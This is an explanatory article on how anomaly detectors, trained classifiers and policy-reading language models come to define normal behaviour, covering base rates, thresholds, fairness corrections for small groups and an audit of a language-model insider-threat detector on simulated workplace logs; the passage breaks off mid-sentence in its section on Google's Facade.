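# How training shapes what anomaly and threat detectors treat as normal behaviour

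## How a detector decides what is normal

Anomaly and threat detectors score people, texts or actions and flag some of them for review or blocking. Banks run them on payments, employers on staff computer logs, social networks on posts, welfare agencies on claims, and AI companies on the output of their own models. Each detector needs a standard of ordinary or acceptable behaviour, and no such standard is neutral, because it comes from the particular people who happen to be in the data, who labelled it or who wrote the rules. A detector may flag someone for harmless habits that those people don't share.

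Most detectors follow one of three designs. An anomaly detector learns what is typical and scores departures from it. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. A policy reader is a language model that receives a written policy with the case and returns a verdict. Many systems chain these designs together, so one product can get its norms from several sources.

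### Anomaly detectors

Statisticians looked for outliers long before machine learning, mainly to remove them, because a few extreme measurements can distort an average. In security work, the goal is to find the outliers, and ordinary behaviour is modelled only to expose what departs from it. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023) borrows its summary of the field from a textbook that says "the data model is everything". According to that summary, virtually every algorithm builds a model of the normal patterns in the data, then scores each case by its deviation from them.

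One common type of detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. The network learns to rebuild patterns that are common in its training data but rebuilds other cases poorly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) write this score in *FAIROD* as s(x) = ‖x − G(x)‖², where x is the case and G(x) is the network's reconstruction.

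For text, the usual counterpart is surprisal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be a piece of a word). The surprisal of the word that actually came next is

surprisal = −log₂ P(word given the words before it).

A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, and 10 bits if the model gave it probability 1/1024. The average surprisal over a passage measures how unfamiliar the passage is to the model. Both a threat and a recipe in a dialect that is rare in the training text can be unfamiliar.

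An anomaly detector learns what is normal mostly from its reference population, meaning the people, texts or agents in its training data. *Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2022) states the standard assumption that the training set contains only normal points. Analysts usually can't guarantee this. Olteanu and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which an analyst needs the true model to pick out the outliers easily, and needs to know the outliers to fit the model easily, but starts with neither. Misconduct that was common when the data was collected therefore counts as normal. The habits of a group that was scarce in the data can look abnormal, for reasons the next section explains.

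P and Abraham (2020) point out in *Fair Outlier Detection* that a model of "mainstream" behaviour may track the majority's identity even after sensitive columns such as ethnicity and religion are deleted, because location, income and occupation carry much of the same information. The choice of columns also shapes what counts as normal, since a detector can only flag a person as unusual in ways that someone decided to record.

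### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier does learn a notion of harm, but indirectly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a policy, and the classifier infers a boundary from what the examples in each group have in common. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so it learns the labellers' interpretation of it.

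Even the wording of the question labellers are asked changes the result. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum, each prohibiting three features. For each code, they collected 20 labellers' answers on each of 2,000 images or text snippets under two conditions. Some labellers saw the code and said whether the item broke it. Others never saw the code and only said whether each feature was present (is the dog large? is the meal high in sugar?), and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation.

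The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically agree. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the feature labellers what the judgement was for did not remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who know they are judging a breach are more lenient in close cases, perhaps because a wrong accusation hurts someone.

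They then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the direct rule judgements. The models trained on feature labels had higher false positive rates in every setting, and they lost about as much accuracy as they would from discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. The rules were fictional and the labellers all came from one crowdworking site, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a real workplace or platform. "False positive" in this experiment means disagreement with the labellers who saw the rule, so someone who took the feature answers as the truth would score the same models differently.

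The other big choice is what to predict. Courts care about reoffending, but nobody observes all offences, so developers train risk tools on rearrest. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested on drug charges. A model that predicts drug arrests perfectly can therefore still give biased estimates of who commits drug offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) discuss a partial remedy in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which is to predict arrests for violent crime, where policing seems to distort the record less.

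### Policy readers

When a detector works by reading a policy, its norm is written down. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a piece of content and a policy written by the developer who deploys the model, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. OpenAI gives the examples of a video game forum that wants to catch posts about cheating and a review site that wants to catch fake reviews. The developer can change the norm by editing the policy, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels and another round of training.

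More recent systems work the same way. *SingGuard* (2026) treats the policy as a list of rules and requires the model either to name the rule a case triggers or to call the case safe. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts a free-text policy, which can also state what is allowed. It has a mode that lists the violated categories before the verdict so that an operator can audit the decision.

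Detectors that read a written policy also rely on other norms. Nemotron has a built-in taxonomy of thirteen core unsafe categories, adapted from an earlier dataset. OpenAI first trained its in-house policy reader by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. A model has to learn how to interpret terms like "manipulative" or "suspicious" from this sort of training. Reading the rules is not always the more accurate method, as OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

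### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Whatever its design, a detector usually finishes by computing a score s(x) for case x and flagging the case if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Policy readers do this too. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) has the model estimate the probability of a violation, given the instruction, the policy and the content, and compares that probability with a cut-off.

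Setting the threshold is a value judgement. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a threshold for pretrial detention. Let r be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released, c the cost of detaining someone and b the benefit of preventing the crime. Detention is worthwhile when r × b ≥ c, or r ≥ c/b. The threshold is 50% if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, and 25% if it is worth four times the cost. Anomaly scores are not probabilities of harm, so they can't be used in this calculation, and P and Abraham note that operators may simply choose how many cases to flag based on how many their staff have time to examine.

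The standard measures are these:

- Flag rate = P(flag), taken within a group: the share of all its cases that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.
- False positive rate, f = P(flag given harmless).
- Miss rate, m = P(no flag given harmful).
- Base rate, p = P(harmful).
- AUROC = P(s(X₊) > s(X₋)), where X₊ is a random harmful case and X₋ a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of detection rate against false positive rate at every threshold.)

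Two relations tie them together:

flag rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are correct. Axelsson expected security staff to stop looking at the alarms at that rate.

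### A worked example

Now add a second group. Suppose a detector scores 10,000 people. Harmless people in a large group of 9,500 have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Harmless people in a small group of 500 follow N(1,1): the same spread, shifted up by one, for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. Leaving real threats aside for a moment, different thresholds give these results:

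| Threshold | Flag rate, large group | Flag rate, small group | Small group's share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47% |

At a threshold of 2, the detector flags about 216 people from the large group and 79 from the small one, so the small group makes up 5% of the people but receives about 27% of the flags. Raising the threshold is the natural response to too many false alarms. This leaves nearly everyone unflagged, but the small group then makes up a larger share of the people still flagged, because the tail of the large group's curve thins out faster.

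Now suppose that 0.1% of each group are real threats and that the detector catches them all at a threshold of 2. The large group has an average of 9.5 threats among roughly 225 flags, so about 4% of its flags are correct. The small group has an average of 0.5 threats among 80 flags, so about 0.6% are correct. An investigator would have to open about 24 files from the large group to find one threat, and about 160 from the small group.

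AUROC can be the same within two groups even when their false positive rates are very different. If the threats in each group scored on average three points above that group's harmless members, with the same spread, AUROC would be 0.98 within both groups, but the false positive rates at a common threshold would still differ sevenfold.

### Why a higher flag rate is not yet proof of error

The small group's extra flags are mistakes in this example only because of the base rate it assumes for that group. If that base rate were 0.7% instead, about 4% of the group's flags would be right, the same as in the large group. Its overall flag rate would rise only from 16.0% to 16.5%, so someone who saw only the flag rates could not tell the two situations apart.

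Comparing false positive rates comes closer to showing whether a detector is unfair to a group, but does not settle it. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model of violent rearrest to records from Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. The model ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but a single threshold gave Black defendants a much higher false positive rate. When a larger share of a group has a high estimated risk, a larger share of its members who turn out harmless will also have scored above the threshold. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on similar grounds that unequal false positive rates alone do not show that anyone faced an unfair risk of error, but that different thresholds would, as would scores that mean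 different things in different groups.

P and Abraham take the opposite view of what fairness requires. They accept that someone might expect true rates to differ between groups and still want groups to be flagged in proportion to their size, since nobody chooses their ethnicity. This claim concerns who should bear the burden of suspicion, and it can be right even when the detector's statistics are correct.

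All of this assumes that somebody knows who is harmless. Often the only record comes from the same process that produced the flags. Suppose that 1% of each group in the worked example has broken some minor rule unrelated to the score, and that investigators discover breaches only among people flagged at a threshold of 2. They will record breaches by about 0.02% of the large group and 0.16% of the small one, a sevenfold difference even though both groups break the rule at the same rate. Shekhar and colleagues warn that such findings can become the labels for a trained classifier, which would learn this difference as if it were real.

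A biased record can hide a disparity as well as create one. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that ProPublica journalists had criticised in 2016 for its higher false positive rate among Black defendants. Critics of that finding attributed the difference to unequal rearrest rates. The researchers therefore tested what would happen if white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but the extra offences went unrecorded. For most ways of distributing those hidden offences across the risk scores, the gaps in error rates were larger than ProPublica had measured. Correcting the detector against the faulty record does not reliably remove the disparity. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that a classifier with equal error rates across groups on the recorded labels can have unequal rates on the true labels if the labelling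 errors differ by group.

The cleanest way to check the base rate is to measure it directly by investigating a random sample of people, regardless of their scores. This is expensive when the harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, full investigations of 500 people would find no threats about 60% of the time.

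## Outlier detection and small groups

In the worked example above, harmless members of the small group had higher anomaly scores. One possible cause is the group's small size, which can raise scores even when nobody has labelled the data or recorded who belongs to which group.

### One average for everyone

Take the simplest possible detector. It sees one number x for each person, predicts the same value c for everybody, and scores each person by squared error, s(x) = (x − c)². Training picks the c with the smallest total error, which is the average of x over the whole population. Suppose 95% of people belong to a group with mean 0 and 5% to a group with mean 1, and both groups have variance 1. Then c = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A group's expected score is its variance plus the squared distance between its mean and c:

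- Large group: 1 + (0 − 0.05)² = 1.0025
- Small group: 1 + (1 − 0.05)² = 1.9025

If the groups were the same size, c would be 0.5 and both would have an expected score of 1.25. In general, when the means differ by d and the variances are equal, the small group's expected score exceeds the large group's by d² × (large share − small share).

The next table assumes normal distributions and a threshold of 4, so that the detector flags anyone at least two units from c.

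| Small group's share | Expected score, large group | Expected score, small group | Flag rate, large group | Flag rate, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.64 | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 1.0025 | 1.9025 | 4.6% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 1.0001 | 1.9801 | 4.6% | 15.8% |

Most of the disparity is there once the group has shrunk to 5%, and shrinking it further adds little.

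The small group's high scores here depend on its size, its difference on the recorded feature, and the detector's use of one average for everyone. If the two means are equal, size makes no difference. If members of the small group are much more alike, with a variance of 0.1, their expected score is 0.1 + 0.9025 = 1.0025, the same as the large group's. A detector that fitted a separate average to each group would give both an expected score of 1, but these groups overlap so much that it would need labels showing who belongs to which.

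### Autoencoders and neighbour density

An autoencoder has the same problem, though less obviously. In *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write its training loss as the small group's total reconstruction error plus the large group's. The network usually reduces this sum most by using its few internal numbers for patterns common in the large group, so it rebuilds the small group's ordinary members less well.

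Neighbour-density detectors compare how tightly packed the data are around each case and around similar cases, instead of fitting an overall model. The best known, the local outlier factor (LOF), finds the k cases most similar to each case and divides the average density around those neighbours by the density around the case itself. A score near 1 is ordinary, and a score well above 1 means that the case is in a sparser area than its neighbours are.

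P and Abraham explain how this can work against a minority. If a dataset is 75% men and 25% women, and the similarity measure tends to place people of the same sex closer together, a man and a woman whom a human judge would find equally unusual can get different scores. The man's nearest neighbours are mostly other men, who are close to him. The dataset has fewer women, so some of the woman's nearest neighbours are men, who are farther away. This lowers the density around her and raises her LOF score.

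They also describe the opposite case. Designers who tune the similarity measure so that men and women mix evenly may forget a smaller gender minority, whose records then end up clustered closely together in the space. LOF would rarely flag those records, because each has plenty of close neighbours.

### What happens in data

Shekhar and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size and then increased the ratio of one to the other. As the ratio rose, an ordinary detector gave the smaller group higher outlier scores and flagged it at a higher rate than the larger group. They also ran an autoencoder on six datasets, four real and two synthetic, leaving the group column out of training. They made 5% of each group true outliers, so a difference in base rates can't explain the gaps between groups.

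| Dataset | True outliers | Small group | Flag rate, large group | Flag rate, small group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | simulated | simulated | 2.6% | 12.8% | 4.9 |
| Synthetic 2 | simulated | simulated | 3.6% | 8.1% | 2.2 |
| Tweets | abusive posts | African-American dialect | 3.7% | 10.2% | 2.8 |
| Credit | late payers | aged 25 or under | 4.5% | 6.4% | 1.4 |
| Adult census | high earners | women | 3.6% | 4.3% | 1.2 |
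| Internet ads | adverts | assigned at random | 2.9% | 3.2% | 1.1 |

The ads dataset works as a control because its groups differ only by chance. One group is four times the size of the other, but their flag rates are nearly equal. In the tweets, only 5% of the small group's posts were abusive but the detector flagged about 10%, so at least half of those flags must be wrong.

The groups in these datasets differ in more than size, so the effect of size can't be isolated. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) therefore simulated 1,000 cases per group with equal base rates and randomly deleted up to 80% of one group. Random deletion makes the group smaller without changing its underlying distribution or base rate. They used the true labels to tune each detector for the best overall accuracy, so that poor settings could not explain any difference in results between the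 groups.

As the group shrank, the autoencoder and isolation forest flagged its remaining members more often and with more false positives. Isolation forest cuts the data at random values and gives high scores to cases that a few cuts separate from the rest, and thinning out a group makes its members easier to separate. LOF flagged the shrinking group less, because the group's true outliers formed a cluster that became harder to tell from its thinned-out ordinary members, and the large group had more false positives. Outlier detectors therefore don't always over-flag small groups.

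Ding and colleagues also proved, for LOF and isolation forest under simplifying assumptions, that a sparser group gets different treatment even if the two groups are the same size. Other causes had effects of their own:

- **Noisier measurements:** extra variance in one group raised its false positives in all four detectors tested, but only when the true outliers were scattered. When they formed a cluster, the detectors were fairly robust.
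- **Hidden subgroups:** splitting one group into many small clusters raised its false positives, most severely with LOF, which eventually stopped flagging anyone in the other group.

The simulations use simple distributions and one cause at a time, so they show what can happen but give little idea of how often it happens.

Unequal surveillance is a further cause, independent of group size. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a 2025 theoretical paper, argues that groups exposed to different amounts of surveillance will have different false positive rates at any common threshold. Suppose a system raises an alert after five chance coincidences, and these follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. People who average one coincidence each have a 0.4% chance of a false alert. If a group is watched twice as closely, so that its members average two,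 the chance rises to 5.3%.

### Changing the objective

FairOD, the detector that Shekhar and colleagues built, adds two terms to the autoencoder's loss:

L = α × L(rebuilding) + (1 − α) × L(parity) + γ × L(ranking)

The settings α and γ control how much each term counts. The parity term is the absolute correlation between anomaly scores and group membership. A detector could satisfy it by flagging people at random, which the designers call "laziness". The ranking term therefore rewards FairOD for preserving the ordinary autoencoder's ranking of people within each group, especially near the top. FairOD needs group membership only during training.

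FairOD brought the two groups' flag rates within half a percentage point of each other on five of the six datasets. On the credit data, it still flagged 4.7% of one group and 6.6% of the other, perhaps partly because of the form of its parity term. Zero correlation between scores and group membership only makes the two groups' average scores equal, while flags depend on the highest scores. No group's AUROC fell by more than 0.005. On the first synthetic dataset, average precision (roughly, how often flags are right going down the ranking) fell from 0.88 to 0.82 in the large group and rose from 0.58 to 0.76 in the small one.

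FairLOF, from P and Abraham, changes the distances instead. For one sensitive attribute, it corrects the distance from a person to their k-th neighbour as follows:

new distance = old distance × (1 − λ × W × share × diversity)

Here λ is a strength setting between 0 and 1, and W grows as the large group becomes more under-represented among the people LOF flags. "Share" is the person's group as a fraction of the data, and "diversity" is the fraction of their neighbours who belong to other groups. FairLOF makes a similar correction to distances between members of different groups, and it reverses the sign of the correction if the large group is over-represented among LOF's flags. The share factor is meant to keep very small groups from getting a huge correction, but it may go too far. With one attribute, W is at most 2 in the published set-up, so the distance can shrink by at most 2% for a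 group that makes up 1% of the data.

P and Abraham had no true outlier labels and measured FairLOF's quality by its agreement with plain LOF. With about 90% of its flags matching LOF's, the mismatch between the make-up of the flagged set and that of the population fell by 30% on average across four datasets, with reductions ranging from 16% to 54%. These results don't show whether FairLOF found fewer real threats.

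A simpler remedy is to rank each group separately and flag the same fraction of each list. Shekhar and colleagues reject this because it uses group membership at decision time, which is unlawful in some settings, and they object to FairLOF for the same reason. P and Abraham accept that such quotas work for a single attribute. But combining 200 nationalities with 10 ethnicities would require 2,000 lists, and investigators may have time for only a few hundred flags.

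*Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) starts with a set of ordinary detectors and adjusts how much each one counts towards the final score. Its objective penalises differences between groups' average scores. It also penalises departures from the original combined scores, with more weight on the cases that ranked highest. AUROC usually fell as the group gap closed. One exception was the breast cancer data, where the original combination was poor, so moving away from it helped. The researchers added the groups artificially in six of their eight datasets.

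Studies disagree about how much detection performance FairOD sacrifices. It still performed well when Ding and colleagues shrank one group, although Akoglu is an author of both that paper and the FairOD paper. Wu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, FairAD, measured an AUROC of about 0.50 for FairOD on all four of their datasets, which is no better than chance. They found the same with groups of equal size, so imbalance did not explain the poor results.

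Their counts for one dataset suggest what went wrong. The dataset contains handwritten digits from two sources, with zeros as the "anomalies". FairOD flagged nearly the same share of digits from each source, about 12%, but it found only about 13% of the zeros, roughly what random flagging would find. This is the laziness that the ranking term was meant to prevent. That term copies the ordinary autoencoder's ranking, so it can't help if that ranking is poor. A faulty configuration is another possible explanation.

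FairAD gives the small group's errors more weight in training and makes the network's internal descriptions of the two groups more similar. In the one-average model, weighting both groups equally when setting c would give each an expected score of 1.25, but the fit would get worse for 95% of people. On the digits, FairAD found 71% of the zeros in the large group and 76% in the small one, but it was still more than three times as likely to flag harmless digits in the small group as in the large one. The gap was much wider for an ordinary detector in the same test, which flagged over a third of the small group's harmless digits and about 1% of the large group's.

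### Should flag rates be equal?

FairOD and FairLOF both aim for equal flag rates across groups, which can cause errors if base rates differ. Suppose two groups of 1,000 contain 100 and 20 real offenders, and investigators can open 120 files. A perfect detector would flag those 120 offenders. If it has to flag 60 people from each group, it misses 40 offenders in the first and flags 40 harmless people in the second. The people wrongly flagged are all in the group with the lower base rate, which may well be the minority that the rule was meant to protect.

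Ding and colleagues argue this point for systems that punish. They accept that equal rates may be more ethical when a system hands out help, such as loans or jobs, but think it can be appropriate to penalise groups at different rates when there is evidence that their base rates differ. In their simulations with unequal base rates, all four detectors, including FairOD, were less often right when they flagged members of the group with the lower base rate. Flags meant to help can also do harm. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines systems that pick out struggling students, points out that wrongly flagging a successful student uses up an advising slot and risks stigma. It therefore judges each fairness method by looking at which students its errors affect.

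P and Abraham reply that the burden of suspicion should be shared whatever the true rates are. They take this from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. Shekhar and colleagues appeal to the same idea but make a narrower claim about cases where minority status does not reflect wrongdoing. Their experiments set the base rates equal, so they don't test the objection.

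Equal flag rates are also a practical choice because an outlier detector has no labels, and flag rates can be compared without knowing who is harmful, unlike false positive rates or miss rates. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, a 2025 paper with a small fairness demonstration on the COMPAS data, instead compares AUROC between age groups because AUROC does not depend on the share of anomalies, but this comparison requires labels.

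Ding and colleagues suggest separate thresholds or separate detectors for each group. Both approaches require knowing group membership at decision time, and neither helps subgroups that the categories combine.

The objection is strongest when the anomaly score is good at finding harm. On the tweets, the ordinary autoencoder's AUROC was 0.57 in the large group and 0.55 in the small one. A detector that weak flags harmful and harmless posts at nearly the same rate. Doubling the base rate of harm would barely change its flag rate, so different base rates could not have produced a gap of almost three to one.

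## Insider threat detection from workplace logs

Insider threats are workers who misuse their legitimate access, for example by copying confidential files before leaving for a competitor. Employers look for them by running outlier detectors on records of everyday computer use. Unlike the datasets in the previous section, these records cover many days for each person. A detector can therefore compare a person's day with other people's days or with that person's other days, and the two comparisons can flag different people.

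Employers have plenty of data to feed an insider threat detector. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews tools including email and web monitoring, keyloggers, cameras and software that analyses access logs. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues recommend tuning these tools to psychological as well as behavioural indicators. A detector may therefore receive information about a worker's psychology along with a record of what the worker did.

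### How a language model scores a working day

Real logs are confidential, so many researchers use the CERT data, simulated logs distributed by Carnegie Mellon University. The logs cover the staff of an invented organisation, some of whom follow scripts for stealing data or causing damage. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audits detectors trained on these logs.

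The main detector starts from Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. A program writes out each worker's day as a short text. The text begins with a profile, which gives the date, the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores, and then describes behaviour, such as the number of computer sessions and the activity in each one. Angdembay fine-tuned the model on 287,827 of these texts, all from workers with no recorded misuse. The fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the original model unchanged.

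The anomaly score for a day is the average surprisal of its text, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A high score means the day's text is hard to predict for a model trained on the other workers' text.

The score is an average that includes the profile, so a worker can get a high score for having an unusual job or personality. Suppose a day's text has 40 profile tokens and 60 behaviour tokens, and two workers behave in equally ordinary ways, averaging 1 nat per behaviour token. If one has a common profile (0.5 nats per token) and the other a rare one (1.5 nats per token), their scores are 0.8 and 1.2 nats per token.

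- Common profile: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8
- Rare profile: 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2

The first worker's behaviour would have to become two-thirds more surprising to reach the score that the second worker gets every day.

Some language-model detectors learn from examples of misconduct as well as normal behaviour. In *DMFI*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune on CERT records labelled normal or abnormal, and one version of their system trains a separate model on each kind. Such a system is a trained classifier, so what it treats as normal depends on the labels as well as on the reference population.

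### Unusual people and unusual days

Angdembay tested the detector on 42,468 days from 149 simulated workers. Seventy of the workers were insiders, with a total of 1,362 "incident days" on which the script had them do something wrong, though much of what they did on those days was still ordinary work. Angdembay used the same predictions to calculate three averages of surprisal, over the whole text, the profile alone and the behaviour alone.

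| Text included in the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-person AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Pooled AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that an incident day scores higher than a normal day belonging to anyone. Within-person AUROC compares an insider's incident days only with that insider's normal days, and Angdembay averages it over the 70 insiders. An analyst deciding which of one person's days to examine needs the within-person ranking.

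The profile mostly adds noise to the score, because a person's job and personality are much the same on the day of a theft as on the day before. Dropping the profile improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders and raised the average by 0.167 (95% interval 0.123 to 0.214).

Pooled AUROC says almost nothing about how well a detector ranks one person's days. It is a weighted average of two parts:

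pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC for pairs of days from the same person) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for pairs from different people)

In this data, 99.53% of the pairs come from different people, so w is 0.0047. If a detector switched from ranking each insider's days perfectly to ranking them exactly backwards, and nothing else changed, pooled AUROC would fall by less than half a percentage point.

Pooled AUROC can be misleading, as an extreme case shows. Suppose 100 workers each have 300 logged days, and one worker is an insider with 10 incident days. The detector gives all of the insider's days the same high score because their profile is rare. Pooled AUROC is 0.995, since the incident days outscore all 29,700 days of the other workers. Within-person AUROC is only 0.5, because the insider's 290 ordinary days score the same as the 10 incident days. The detector would have flagged the insider before they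 did anything wrong, and it would also flag an innocent colleague with an equally rare profile.

The CERT results are less extreme. Dropping the profile raised both measures by similar amounts, so someone who looked only at the pooled figures would still have picked the better score, but would not have known whether it was better at spotting unusual people or unusual days.

Comparing workers with their own past helps avoid flagging people just because they always differ from their colleagues. But new employees have no past to compare with, and the method can miss someone who has been copying files for a year, because the copying has become part of their normal behaviour. Angdembay also warns that a better ranking of days does not establish that an employer would make fewer investigations or false accusations at the threshold it actually uses.

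### Identical behaviour under another worker's profile

The profile can affect the result even if it doesn't count towards the score, because the model reads it first and can use it to predict the behaviour that follows.

To test this, Angdembay replaced the worker's organisational details and personality scores in each of the 1,362 incident days with those of a randomly assigned non-insider, leaving the behaviour unchanged. Angdembay ran both versions of each day through the original and fine-tuned models, and counted only the behaviour tokens towards the score.

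| Data | Insiders | Change in surprisal, fine-tuned model | Change in surprisal, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT r4.2 (main data) | 70 | +0.1535 nats per token | −0.0008 |
| CERT r6.2 (larger simulation) | 5 | +0.1158 | −0.0093 |

An increase of 0.1535 nats means the model gave behaviour tokens about 14% less probability, on a geometric average, when the profile belonged to somebody else.

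This is good evidence that fine-tuning created the dependence. The two models were given the same texts and differ only in whether the adapter is switched on, but the original model had never learned how people with a given profile behave in this organisation. If the swapped texts had been clumsy or badly formed, the original model should have predicted them less well too. Swapping profiles of different lengths moved the behaviour tokens on 768 of the days. On the 594 days where their positions stayed the same, the gap between the two models was slightly larger, at 0.167 nats.

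Two workers who do the same things can therefore get different scores, even from a detector that is meant to score only behaviour. This does not show that any particular group gets higher scores, because the swap paired each worker's behaviour with the wrong profile and the model responded to the mismatch. In a real workplace, the effect would be greatest for people who work differently from most others with the same job or personality scores.

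Sometimes an analyst should look at a mismatch between an employee's job and their activity. Reading salary records, for example, is normal for a payroll clerk but odd for a warehouse manager. Angdembay therefore says that a profile can be legitimate context and that its influence is not automatically discriminatory. Personality scores are harder to defend as context than job titles, but the experiment swapped the two together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

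### Explanations that depend on the comparison group

An analyst who receives an alert will want to know why the detector raised it. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the detector's internal state into a small number of recurring patterns called features. The explanation is the set of features that are most active on incident days relative to some reference population, though these may not show how the model represents insider behaviour.

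The r6.2 data contain only five insiders, with 6, 45, 20, 1 and 1 incident days, so an average over all incident days mostly reflects the insider with 45. When Angdembay chose features using four insiders at a time and tested them on the fifth, the five features from the original method were active on only 14 of the 73 incident days, all from two of the insiders.

Changing the reference population, or giving each insider equal weight, replaced many of the selected features. The features chosen by comparing insiders with their own normal days, with each person weighted equally, were active on 39 days and in all five insiders. However, a single person supplied 78 to 94% of the difference used to select them. In two of the five test insiders, these features were less active on incident days than on normal days. The problem was milder in the main r4.2 data, where one of the five features got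 83% of its activity from one of the 35 insiders used to choose it.

Angdembay also tested whether the detector relied on the five r4.2 features by switching them off. Its predictions on incident days got worse by 0.0044 nats per token, far less than the effect of swapping profiles. The damage, relative to that from switching off five other commonly active features, was smaller on incident days than on matched normal days. The model used these features to predict behaviour in general, with no sign that they mattered more when someone was misbehaving.

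Even this kind of test depends on how the auditor measures similarity. To isolate what the features do, an auditor compares removing them with a control, the most similar change to the model's internal state that leaves the features alone. There are at least two standard measures of similarity. Angdembay calculated how far the measure would have to move, in the least favourable direction, for the features' apparent effect to vanish. In 33 of 34 runs across seven language models, shifting the measure by at most 18% of the distance between the two standard ones removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random shifts of the same size usually left the effect intact, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the weakness. Most of these runs used general-purpose models, to test whether the pattern was peculiar to the audited detectors. In the trained detectors, the effect was often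 too small to measure.

To contest an alert, a worker would therefore need to know whom the detector's operators compared them with, as well as which features the operators named. For this reason, Angdembay recommends that audits disclose the comparison population.

### What simulated workers can show

The audit's main weakness is that the people in the CERT data are simulated. The simulation's designers decided how closely behaviour follows from a person's job and personality, so the size of the profile effect may be quite different in a real company. The audit uses real activity logs only to test distance measures. Angdembay states that the results do not demonstrate a demographic fairness violation.

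Simulated ordinary behaviour may also be too easy to predict. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2026), in *Facade*, which describes a detector used at Google, criticise the CERT data for generating harmless activity by random sampling. They say that real employees are much more varied and that false positive rates measured on CERT may therefore be too low. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, cites a comparison that fits this criticism. Existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on a newer and more varied simulation. (F1 combines the share of threats found with the share of flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

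Despite these criticisms, Angdembay's swap experiment establishes that fine-tuning on a workforce can make identical behaviour score differently under different profiles. The simulation can't show how often this leads to a wrongful investigation in real workplaces.

### How Google defines normal access

Google has used Facade since 2018. It scores individual events, such as an employee opening a document, querying a database table or visiting an internal website, and defines normal access by reference to the employee's colleagues.

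Facade describes each employee mainly by the people they meet, review code with, or share a manager or budget unit with. It also uses the employee's job type and length of employment. It describes each document or other resource by who has opened it before, giving more weight to frequent users. One neural network turns the employee's description into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the resource. The anomaly score is the distance between the two lists, so opening a file counts as normal if similar employees usually open it.

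The training needs no examples of misconduct. The system takes real events and creates false ones by pairing one employee's description with a resource that somebody else opened. It then learns to give the real pairs low scores and the mismatched pairs high ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this amounts to ranking events by a quantity called lift, with the lowest lift counted as most suspicious:

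lift = P(action given the employee's description) / P(action)

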